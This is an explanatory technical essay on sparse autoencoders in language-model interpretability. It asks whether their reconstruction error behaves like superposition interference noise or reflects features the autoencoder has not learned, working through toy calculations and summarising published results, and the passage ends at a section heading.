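# Whether sparse autoencoder reconstruction error behaves like superposition interference noise

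## Sparse autoencoders, their error, and interference

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break a larger network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into parts that a person can name. The larger network is usually a language model. SAEs are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. An SAE rebuilds a long list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learned in training. The rebuilt list never quite matches the original, and researchers sometimes call the difference "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists an Anthropic report in which SAEs for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

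One guess is that much of this remainder is interference, a kind of crosstalk that should appear whenever a network stores more properties of its input than it has numbers to store them in. Judging this guess requires an account of how a model might store these properties.

### Features as directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector x of d numbers, called the activation. In Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, mid-sized open models often used in SAE research, d is below 5,000.

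The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything clean. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that meaning sits in directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this mentions a dog", and each feature i has its own direction wᵢ. The activation is then a weighted sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this token, and it is zero when the feature is absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives two reasons to believe something like this. First, word vectors seem to work this way. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Second, networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has a direction.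 It does so with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which means the directions overlap somewhat.

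The trade is worthwhile when features are rare. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features sharing a single number. Each feature is present (strength 1) with probability p, independently of the other. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. Reading a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². Both features are then missed, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always guessing that the second is absent gives an expected squared error of p. If each feature is present on 1% of tokens, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, fifty times as much.

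This also holds beyond the tiny case. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses a network that compresses many features into d dimensions and then cubes the values it reads out. Storing features in perpendicular directions can reduce the loss by at most order pd, while letting them overlap can reduce it by order pd³ if the features are numerous and rare enough.

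Small networks, at least, can learn such arrangements through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to pass five features through two numbers. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

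### Interference with three directions in a plane

The arithmetic of overlap is easiest to see with three features in two dimensions. Take three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. Now let feature 1 alone be active, at strength 1, so that x = (1, 0). Reading each feature by its dot product with x gives 1 for feature 1, which is correct, and −0.5 for each of the other two, which are in fact absent. Those two false readings are interference. For any set of unit directions the rule is:

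reading of feature i = fᵢ + (the sum, over every other active feature j, of fⱼ × wᵢ·wⱼ)

Everything after the plus sign is interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the table of all these dot products the "interference matrix". In the example, it has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

Strengths are never negative here, so a negative reading must be false. A network can remove it with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the ReLU, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which match the true strengths. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe negative interference as free when only one feature is active.

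When two features are active, they interfere. If features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87), and each reads 0.5 instead of 1 because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. With all three on, the directions cancel and x is (0, 0), so no readout could distinguish this token from one with no active features. Interference can also raise a reading. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, two of them active, in which a feature of true strength 1 reads as 1.31. That is 1 plus the cosine of 72 degrees, the angle between neighbours in a pentagon.

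### What a sparse autoencoder does

In a real model nobody knows the directions wᵢ in advance. An SAE is an attempt to find them from a large sample of activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list h of m numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation:

h = σ(E(x − c) + b)

SAE(x) = Dh + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and training sets all four. Each of the m entries of h belongs to one latent, a unit of the dictionary, and each latent has its own direction, a column of D. The hope is that latents match features of the model, but nothing guarantees it. The number m is the SAE's width, and it is much larger than d: 16,000 latents is a small SAE by current standards. (Details vary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves out the subtraction of c in the encoder, for instance.)

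The function σ determines which latents are active, meaning nonzero. Three versions are common. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, keeps a value unchanged if it is above its threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

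loss = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + sparsity penalty

The first part is the squared length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part is a penalty that pushes the number of active latents down. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, takes as its baseline the older ReLU design, in which the penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the latent values. For JumpReLU, the penalty is λ times the number of active latents. TopK needs no penalty because k already fixes that number.

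The rest of the vocabulary follows from these equations:

- The SAE error is the vector x − SAE(x).
- L0 is the number of active latents, either on one token or averaged over many.
- The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared length of the error, divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always answering with the mean.

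### A reconstruction by hand

If training goes perfectly in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the SAE has three latents, which point along w₁, w₂ and w₃. The encoder computes each latent's activation with a dot product followed by a ReLU, and all offsets are zero.

| Active features | Activation x | Latents h | SAE(x) | SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
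| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With one feature active, the reconstruction is exact. With two, interference halves both readings, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be and the missing half is SAE error. Suppose tokens with one active feature and tokens with two are equally common, and all features are equally likely to be active. The average L0 is then 1.5. The squared error is 0.25 on half the tokens and zero on the rest, and the variance is 1, so the FVU is 12.5% even though the SAE has every direction right.

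In the bottom row, interference is as bad as it can be, since the SAE misses all three features, yet the SAE error is zero. This is possible because interference is a mistake in reading a feature, while SAE error is the vector difference between an activation and its reconstruction. Interference can produce SAE error, as in the middle row, but a large amount of one does not imply a large amount of the other. Shi and colleagues make a more general version of this point, warning that a known lower bound on the total overlap between directions does not carry over to the error of an SAE, whose encoder is nonlinear.

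The gap between the two also appears in experiments. The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial activations with known features. As the overlap between features increases, most kinds of SAE explain less of the variance, as the interference account predicts. One kind, which uses matching pursuit to pick latents one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, explains more of the variance, but its latents match the true features less well.

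### What the error costs the model

FVU measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation, but not how much that difference changes the model's predictions. To measure this, researchers run the model on some text, splice in the SAE reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer, and run the remaining layers on it. Then they compare the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified model.

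The usual measure is the rise in cross-entropy when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so if that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, cross-entropy rises by 0.22. Papers often convert the rise into "loss recovered", the share of the loss increase from removing the activation that the reconstruction avoids. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activation set to zero. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss. If the comparison replaces the activation with its average instead and the loss is only 6, the same SAE recovers 90%. So one can't compare these percentages across papers without checking the baseline.

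KL divergence measures how much splicing changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one that came next. If p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after splicing, KL divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy on a single token can fall when splicing happens to raise the probability of the correct token, so KL divergence is the better measure of how much splicing disturbs the model's predictions.

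### Three answers

Superposition predicts crosstalk, and SAEs leave error. Is the error that crosstalk? The literature offers roughly three answers.

Under the interference account (the middle row of the table), SAE reconstruction error behaves largely like interference noise. Overlap between features would make the SAE misestimate their strengths or activate the wrong latents, and these mistakes would add up to the error vector.

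A second view is that the error is structure the SAE has not learned, or cannot learn. If we remove the third latent from the toy SAE and input a token with only feature 3 active, both remaining readings are negative, the reconstruction is zero, and all of w₃ ends up in the error. In a real model, the missing structure could be features too rare to get their own latent, or something that isn't a sparse sum of directions. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggests two more candidates: features that the model spreads over several layers, and logical combinations of simpler features, though its attempts to find such combinations in the error were inconclusive.

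The SAE can also introduce error on features it has learned, and the penalty in a ReLU SAE is enough to cause this. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the latent activation h that minimises (1 − h)² + λh is 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, h is 0.9, so the reconstruction loses a tenth of the feature.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the error as a sum of three terms:

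SAE error = dense part + features not learned + introduced error

The dense part is whatever in the activation is not a sparse sum of directions, and introduced error is the error on features the SAE did learn. Interference has no separate term. If it contributes, it does so by causing introduced error, which makes the interference answer and the SAE-made answer harder to separate than they look. In the middle row of the table, a better encoder would have set the latents to 1, 1 and 0 and rebuilt the activation exactly, so the error can be attributed about equally well to the overlap or the encoder. A fair test is whether the error would remain if the features did not overlap, and some of it does. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trains SAEs on artificial features that are perpendicular but tend to occur together, and when L0 is too low, the latents become mixtures of several features.

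The question matters because people would like to use SAE error as evidence that large language models use superposition. Nobody can look up a model's true features, so the evidence has to be indirect. SAE error would be such evidence if it grew with the number of active features as crosstalk should, was about as predictable from the activation as crosstalk should be, and disturbed the model about as much as crosstalk should when spliced in. Each of these could turn out false. Engels and colleagues found, for example, that a linear map can predict a good part of the error from the activation, although the word "noise" suggests otherwise. But if defenders of the interference account are willing to call any leftover error interference, whatever its size, shape or effect, then the existence of SAE error is no evidence for superposition, because they would have said the same about any error.

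## The case for interference, and what it predicts

Overlap between features alone does not cause SAE error. If an activation is exactly a sum of a few feature directions, a dictionary containing those directions can rebuild it exactly, even if they aren't perpendicular, provided each one gets the right strength. This was the case in the toy example with features 1 and 2 active.

Overlap makes the correct feature strengths harder to find, and how much harder depends on the method. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two rare features share a single stored number. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout of the same number leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

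They also compare methods for larger sets. For a single linear map to read back every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k². A sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of directions that add up to x, can succeed when the number of dimensions grows only about as fast as k, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 60 active features, ignoring constants, the linear map needs thousands of dimensions, while the sparse optimisation can succeed with hundreds.

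An SAE's encoder is closer to the linear map, because it computes every latent in a single pass without checking whether the active latents add up to x. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes interference as the drawback of having more effective features than neurons. This drawback therefore arises when the features are read. Interference can explain SAE error only if something misreads overlapping features, and the two candidates are the SAE's encoder and the model itself.

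### Two routes into the error

On the encoder route, the activation is a clean sum of features, and only the SAE's encoder misreads it.

On the model route, the activation is no longer a clean sum when it reaches the SAE. Earlier layers also have to read overlapping features to compute new ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses units that compute a yes-or-no function of superposed features by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Such a unit fails when interference exceeds its margin, the distance between the correct sum and the threshold. Shi and colleagues report a related result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. So a model could have room to store all its features and still make mistakes when computing with them.

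The model's mistakes add to SAE error only if they are small and numerous, though. If a layer wrongly switches on the feature "mentions a dog" at full strength, the SAE can reconstruct the dog direction with its dog latent, just as it would if the text did mention a dog. But if the layer wrongly switches on thousands of features a little, no sum of a few directions can reproduce the result. The leftover belongs to the dense part of the three-part split by Engels and colleagues. Interference can therefore contribute to SAE error through the dense part as well as through introduced error, which was the only route when x was assumed to be a clean sum.

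### How large random interference should be

The calculations below are new, not taken from a paper. They concern the encoder route and assume the following:

- The activation has d = 3,584 numbers, as in Gemma 2 9B, and the model has 131,072 features, each with a random direction of length 1.
- Exactly k features are active, chosen at random, all at strength 1, and x is their sum.
- The SAE has one latent per feature with exactly the right direction, and its encoder reads each latent with a dot product.

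The dot product of two random directions has mean zero and variance 1/d. An inactive feature's reading is the sum of k of these dot products, one for each active feature, so its variance is k/d. (For an active feature it is (k − 1)/d, because a feature does not interfere with itself.) The typical size of the interference is therefore √(k/d), and *The Ball and the Box* gives the same order of magnitude. With 60 active features, this is 0.13, compared with a true strength of 1.

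Now suppose the SAE somehow knows which latents should be active and only has to set their strengths, for which it uses the readings. Each of the k strengths is off by a random amount with variance (k − 1)/d. Since the directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared mistakes add up, and the squared length of the error is about k(k − 1)/d. The squared length of the activation is about k. Dividing one by the other gives

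FVU ≈ (k − 1)/d

For k = 60 this is 59/3,584, or 1.6%. The next term in the average, (k − 1)(k − 2)/d², adds less than 0.03 percentage points. The ratio stays the same if strengths differ, because the error and the activation both scale with the sum of the squared strengths.

In practice the encoder also has to choose which latents are active. If the true strengths are 0 and 1, the obvious threshold is 0.5. Interference that sums many small random terms is close to normally distributed. The expected number of inactive latents above the threshold is therefore roughly 131,072 times the probability that a normal variable is more than 0.5/√(k/d) standard deviations above its mean.

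| Active features k | Typical interference | FVU with the right latents | Inactive latents above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.8% | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 1.6% | 7 |
| 120 | 0.18 | 3.3% | 410 |

The FVU in the third column only doubles each time k doubles. The number of false latents increases by a factor of more than 100,000, because the threshold falls from more than five standard deviations to less than three.

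Training could move the threshold. At k = 60, a threshold of 0.6 keeps out nearly all of the seven false latents and almost never misses an active one, giving an FVU of about 2%. At k = 120, the best threshold is about 0.7, but it still lets in around 9 false latents and misses about 6 of the 120 active ones, giving an FVU of roughly 12%. So even with tuned thresholds, going from 30 active features to 120 raises the FVU about fifteenfold.

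Whether features have equal strengths does matter for choosing latents, because most of the interference comes from strong features and drowns out the weak ones. If strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak features and a few strong ones, a tuned threshold at k = 60 misses more than half of the active features and leaves an FVU of about 6%. This is probably the best form of the encoder argument. The SAE has learned all of these weak features and would detect each one if it were active alone, but it cannot distinguish them from crosstalk.

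How well could a linear map predict this error from the activation? The error is a fixed function of x, because the encoder is, so a sufficiently complicated predictor could get it exactly right. A linear map can't, since the misreading of each feature depends on which other features happen to be active. If the directions are spread evenly over the space, the best linear prediction can only be some multiple of x. In the case where the SAE knows the right latents, the dot product of the error with x averages −k(k − 1)/d. (It is negative because interference makes the reconstruction slightly too long.) The best multiple is therefore −(k − 1)/d, and the squared length of the prediction is k × ((k − 1)/d)². Dividing this by the squared length of the error, k(k − 1)/d, leaves a predictable share of

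(k − 1)/d ≈ k/d

At k = 60, a linear map predicts 1.6% of the error. The share remains a few percent when the latents are chosen with a tuned threshold.

The model route allows a rougher estimate. Suppose an earlier layer computes all 131,072 features, writes them along new random directions, and lets through 5% of the false reading on each inactive one. Together, these leaks have about 9% of the squared length of the true features. This percentage doesn't depend on k, because both squared lengths grow in proportion to k. A linear map would again predict only a small share, about equal to the leaks' share of the variance. If the layer lets through only 1%, the 9% falls to less than 0.4%, so this route depends heavily on how well the model filters its own noise.

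### Can training avoid the crosstalk?

One might expect a trained SAE to do better than random directions and plain dot products. For linear readings, it can't do much better on average. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a lower limit that covers every linear readout, provided it reads each feature at its true strength when the feature is alone. With F features in d dimensions, the average squared crosstalk between two features is at least

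(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

Three directions at 120 degrees meet this limit exactly, with a value of 1/4, the square of 0.5. For 131,072 features in 3,584 dimensions, the limit is 97% of the 1/d used above. Borobia and colleagues also checked random directions numerically and found them within 0.05% of the limit. The largest overlap between any two directions matters too. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner note that random constructions reach overlaps of order √(log d / d), while a careful construction from finite field theory keeps every overlap to order 1/√d. At d = 3,584, the first is about three times the second, ignoring constants.

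Borobia and colleagues computed the least crosstalk that any linear readout could achieve for 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. All 40 had more crosstalk than a matrix of random directions with the same shape, by between about 0.5% and 20%. They also examined SAEs trained with the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of a model, and these stayed within 0.7% of the limit. The extra crosstalk therefore comes from something the model learned, not from SAE training itself.

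This limit applies to the average over all pairs of features, but an activation with 60 active features involves only the overlaps among those 60 and their overlaps with the latents that might wrongly switch on. Those 60 features aren't a random sample. For example, a text that mentions Christmas is more likely than others to mention December. The model could therefore arrange its directions so that the most common overlaps do little harm, or even help.

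### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how overlap can help. They allow feature directions of any length, so that the reading of feature i becomes

reading = ‖wᵢ‖² × fᵢ + interference + bias

If two features always occur together at the same strength f, a model can give both the same direction, each with a squared length of 0.5. Each feature then contributes 0.5f to its own reading, and interference from its partner adds the other 0.5f, bringing the reading to the correct value, f. This arrangement uses one dimension instead of two, and the squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2. The lower total helps when training uses weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

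Prieto and colleagues generalise this. If features vary together so regularly that they form no more independent patterns than there are dimensions, a linear autoencoder can arrange the directions so that the interference on each feature is an exact multiple of its true strength. It can then reconstruct the features perfectly, even though they outnumber the dimensions. When features are rare and almost unrelated, interference behaves as unstructured noise, and the network has to remove it with a ReLU and a negative bias. Features in real text fall between these two cases.

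To test real text, they built a dataset with known features. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and is on if that word appears in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained small autoencoders to compress these lists of words into a few hundred to a thousand numbers and then reconstruct them. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in language models, with December next to January. No month's direction was perpendicular to all the others, yet a linear readout explained 98% of the months' variance.

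Both mechanisms affect the feature for the word "Beatles". The network barely reconstructs "Beatles" when no other word is present. In real passages, it explains more than half of the word's variance because related words raise the reading. The context improves the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contain "Beatles". When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias hold the reading at zero.

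However, this kind of helpful interference was not typical. In a network with an 800-dimensional layer, Prieto and colleagues classified the 522 most frequent words as readable by a linear map and another 4,073 as readable only with the help of the ReLU. They used a fairly lenient cut-off of half the variance. Their networks also tie the encoder to the decoder and take words as features, and nobody knows the corresponding proportions for a language model.

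This changes the pattern expected in SAE error. A feature that relies on others that usually occur with it becomes harder to read when they are missing, so interference errors would depend on whether the active features usually occur together. The number of active features could matter much less. An extra active feature could even lower the error if it usually occurs with the others.

### Interference inside trained SAEs

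Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, carry the same idea over to SAEs trained on language models. There the true features are unknown, so they measure interactions between latents. For two latents, they define effective interference as a product of three factors:

effective interference = overlap × co-activation frequency × magnitude

The overlap is the dot product of the two latents' decoder directions. The co-activation frequency is the share of tokens on which both latents are active, and the magnitude is the average product of their values on those tokens. Effective interference is therefore zero for two latents that point in nearly the same direction but are never active together, and it can be large for two that overlap slightly if they are often active together at high values.

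Positive effective interference makes the reconstruction longer than expected from its parts, and negative interference makes it shorter. Costa and Tolooshams call these cases constructive and destructive, but warn that the terms don't indicate whether the reconstruction gets better or worse. Its quality also depends on how well it lines up with x.

A separate condition is that, if the values of a given set of active latents minimise the squared error, the remaining error must be perpendicular to the direction of each active latent (unless the best value for some latent would be negative). Otherwise, a small change in some latent's value would reduce the error. The toy example with features 1 and 2 active fails this test. Its error is (0.25, 0.43), which has a dot product of 0.25 with each active direction, so both latents should have higher values. Interference on the encoder route generally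 causes this kind of failure when it distorts the latents' values. The test can miss interference that makes the encoder choose the wrong latents, because the values can still be the best ones for that wrong set.

Costa and Tolooshams tested this on SAEs with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active per token, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model with d = 768. They used TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK picks the largest values across a whole batch, so the number of active latents per token can vary. Matryoshka requires the first part of the dictionary to give a good reconstruction without the rest. For each kind, they started with a tied encoder, which reads each latent with a dot product along its own decoder direction, and then relaxed the constraints. The table gives the FVU on held-out text.

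| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no bias | 11.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Tied, with a learned bias for each latent | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Tied, with a learned gain for each latent | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Separate encoder directions, no bias | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The bias and the gain help because much of the crosstalk is regular. Suppose latents 1 and 2 overlap by 0.3, and latent 2 is active at strength 1 on 80% of the tokens where latent 1 is active. Latent 1 then reads too high by 0.24 on average, and a bias of −0.24 removes that average. The reading is still 0.06 too high when both latents are active, and 0.24 too low when only latent 1 is. Costa and Tolooshams derived the bias each latent would need to cancel its average crosstalk. The learned biases matched closely, especially in the TopK and BatchTopK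 SAEs.

When the encoder instead has its own directions, the decoder directions of two latents that are often active together lean towards each other, while each one's encoder direction barely responds to the other. This is possible because a latent can be detected along one direction and reconstructed along another. An SAE can therefore have a lot of overlap in its decoder but little crosstalk in its readings, so one can't infer misreading from decoder overlap alone.

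The table contains evidence both for and against the interference account. Untying the encoder removed 30 to 32% of the error in three kinds of SAE and 17% in JumpReLU, so interference through the encoder probably caused a real part of the error in the tied versions. The dictionaries also changed, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to better readings. But about 8% of the variance remained unexplained even after the SAE had avoided most of the crosstalk between pairs that are often active together.

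The size of this remainder is weak evidence by itself, because random interference could account for almost any FVU that SAEs have at 768 dimensions. For Pythia, the formula for random directions gives 39/768, or 5%, if the SAE is given the right latents. If a TopK encoder has to select from 16,384 equally strong features, a calculation like the earlier one gives nearly 30%. The measured errors fall between these two values.

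The latents' distance from their best values is more informative. The error's dot products with the active latents shrank during training but never reached zero, so the encoders did not set the latents to their best values. In the tied SAEs with a bias, the average remaining dot product was 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK and 0.11 to 0.14 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU. These numbers are in activation units and don't translate directly into a share of the error, but they do show that some avoidable error remains, as the encoder route requires.

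Costa and Tolooshams also varied k, the number of active latents in TopK SAEs. Net interference followed no consistent trend as k increased, because more pairs were active together but each pair was weaker, and overlaps of opposite sign partly cancelled. This was an illustration with one training run per setting, and k is a setting of the SAE, not the number of features active in the model. Still, the result undermines the idea that interference must increase with the number of active latents.

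Another reason for caution about all of these measurements is that interference between latents depends partly on the particular dictionary. When Costa and Tolooshams trained the same SAE from different random seeds, only 3 to 25% of the latents, depending on the kind of SAE, had a close match in the other run.

### What each version predicts

The interference account thus has two versions, and their predictions differ on almost everything one can measure. In the table, k is the number of the model's features active on a token, and L0 is at best a proxy for it.

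| | Random interference | Structured interference |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with k | On the encoder route, FVU rises in proportion to k at first, then much faster as the encoder picks wrong latents. On the model route it can stay flat | No fixed trend. FVU depends on which features occur together and can fall when usual companions are present |
| Share a linear map can predict | About k/d, a few percent at most | Anywhere from low to high, since regular crosstalk follows the activation |
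| Better codes for the same dictionary | Encoder-route error mostly disappears. Model-route error stays | The same |
| Effect of splicing | About that of random noise of the same size, or less if the model filters such noise | Can be larger than random noise, because the error lies along directions that the model uses |

"Better codes" means keeping the dictionary and solving for the best choice and strength of latents on each token, instead of relying on the encoder. The two versions agree only on this prediction, which separates both from the view that the dictionary is missing something. A drop in error could also come from using wrong latents to fit the leftover, as the matching-pursuit SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* seem to have done. If the error doesn't drop, that is hard to reconcile with the encoder route.

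The random interference hypothesis is easy to refute because it makes numerical predictions. With 60 active features in 3,584 dimensions, it allows an FVU of about 2% if the features have equal strengths and about 6% if their strengths are exponentially distributed. An FVU of 20 or 30% on such tokens would be strong evidence against it on the encoder route. On either route, the hypothesis would also be doubtful if a linear map predicted, say, half of the error, or if splicing in the reconstruction raised the model's loss several times as much as adding random noise of the same size as the error.

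Structured interference could be consistent with all of these results, which is a weakness of the hypothesis. High linear predictability and a large effect on the model both fit it, but they also fit an SAE that is missing features. To be testable, the hypothesis has to specify which overlaps cause the error. For instance, it should predict that the error on a token mentioning the Beatles has an unusually large component along the Beatles direction when the features that usually occur with it are absent. If the errors are unrelated to which features normally occur together, or if the error is already perpendicular to the active latents and better codes barely reduce it, then structured interference in the encoder isn't the main cause.

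Even a clear link between SAE errors and feature co-occurrence would not show that the errors come from interference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, SAEs whose L0 was too low mixed features that occur together even when those features were perpendicular, and adding small overlaps made the results slightly noisier without changing the pattern. Evidence for structured interference would have to show that the errors depend on how much features overlap, not only on which features occur together.

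The model route is the hardest to test, because better codes don't remove the error it produces, and how that error grows with k depends on how the model filters noise. It does predict that the remaining error is a dense mixture of many weak features. If a second SAE trained on the error learned a few strong features that the first dictionary lacked, the part of the error they explain would not be interference of either kind.

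## The case that the error is structure the autoencoder has not learned

The main rival to the interference account is that most of the error is real content of the activation missing from the reconstruction, as when the toy SAE lost its third latent. A wider SAE might learn some of this content, but the rest might have a shape that SAEs of the usual design can't learn at any practical width.

### Three terms and what width does to them

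Engels and colleagues derive their three-part split of the error from a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a sparse sum of directions makes up only part of the activation:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ + dense(x)

The dense part could be Gaussian noise, a nonlinear code, or anything else that doesn't fit into a few dimensions. Engels and colleagues then assume that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, though imperfectly. Writing f̂ᵢ and ŵᵢ for the SAE's version of strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the error is

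SAE error = dense(x) + (sum over i ≤ m of fᵢwᵢ − f̂ᵢŵᵢ) + (sum over i > m of fᵢwᵢ)

The first sum is the introduced error and the second is the features not learned.

A wider SAE learns more features, so the last term shrinks. How fast it shrinks depends on how quickly features get rarer. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that the i-th most common feature is active on a share of tokens proportional to i^−(1+α). An SAE that has learned the m most common features then leaves out an amount proportional to m^−α. This amount goes to zero as m grows, but slowly when α is small. With α = 0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many latents.

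The dense part of the error should barely change as the dictionary gets wider. If it is Gaussian noise in 3,584 dimensions and the dictionary has 131,072 random directions, a rough calculation shows that the best-aligned direction captures about 0.6% of the noise's squared length. A dictionary ten times as wide raises this only to 0.7%. An active latent removes far more error when it represents a real feature, which it can reconstruct completely.

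Engels and colleagues expect introduced error to stay mostly constant too. This is less obvious, because a wider dictionary has more latents that could wrongly switch on. Their model predicts that total error falls as fewer features are missing, towards a plateau produced by the other two terms.

Consistent with this, they found that on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well. So small and large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. A plateau that dominates the error would have this effect, but so would rare features missing from both dictionaries.

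### A power law plus a constant

The evidence for a plateau goes back to Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, and looked for a formula that gives the error from the SAE's size. A power law fitted substantially better with a constant added. With their coefficients, and with L0 as the fixed number of active latents per token, the formula is

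FVU = 0.61 × L0^0.26 × m^−a + 0.27 × L0^−0.085, where a = 0.017 + 0.042 × ln(L0)

The part before the plus sign falls as the width m grows, and it falls faster when more latents are active. The part after it doesn't depend on width. The values in the table are calculated from this formula, not measured directly.

| L0 | FVU with 131,072 latents | FVU with 16 million latents | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
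| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 64 | 37% | 26% | 19% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

At L0 = 64, the constant makes up half of the error for an SAE with 131,072 latents and more than 70% for the largest SAE they trained, which has 16 million. The formula holds only while L0 is small compared with d, since reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches d.

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant. They guessed that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind this guess. When SAEs were trained on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, their error fell with width at an exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 for activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model of comparable dimension. Making an SAE ten times wider therefore removes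 about 9% of the error on noise and 45% on real activations.

However, the constant is extrapolated from a limited range of widths, and over that range it can't be distinguished from a term that falls very slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, by covering the whole space with directions. So the constant is better read as error that shrinks too slowly with width to notice than as error that no dictionary could remove.

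A plateau doesn't rule out interference either, because the FVU calculated for random directions with the right latents, (k − 1)/d, doesn't depend on dictionary width. The size of the plateau is harder to explain this way. OpenAI has not published d for GPT-4, but with 64 active features the formula gives 19% only if d is about 330, less than half the dimension of GPT-2 small. Wrongly chosen latents, or many more active features than active latents, could raise the FVU.

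### Why one direction per latent can leave error

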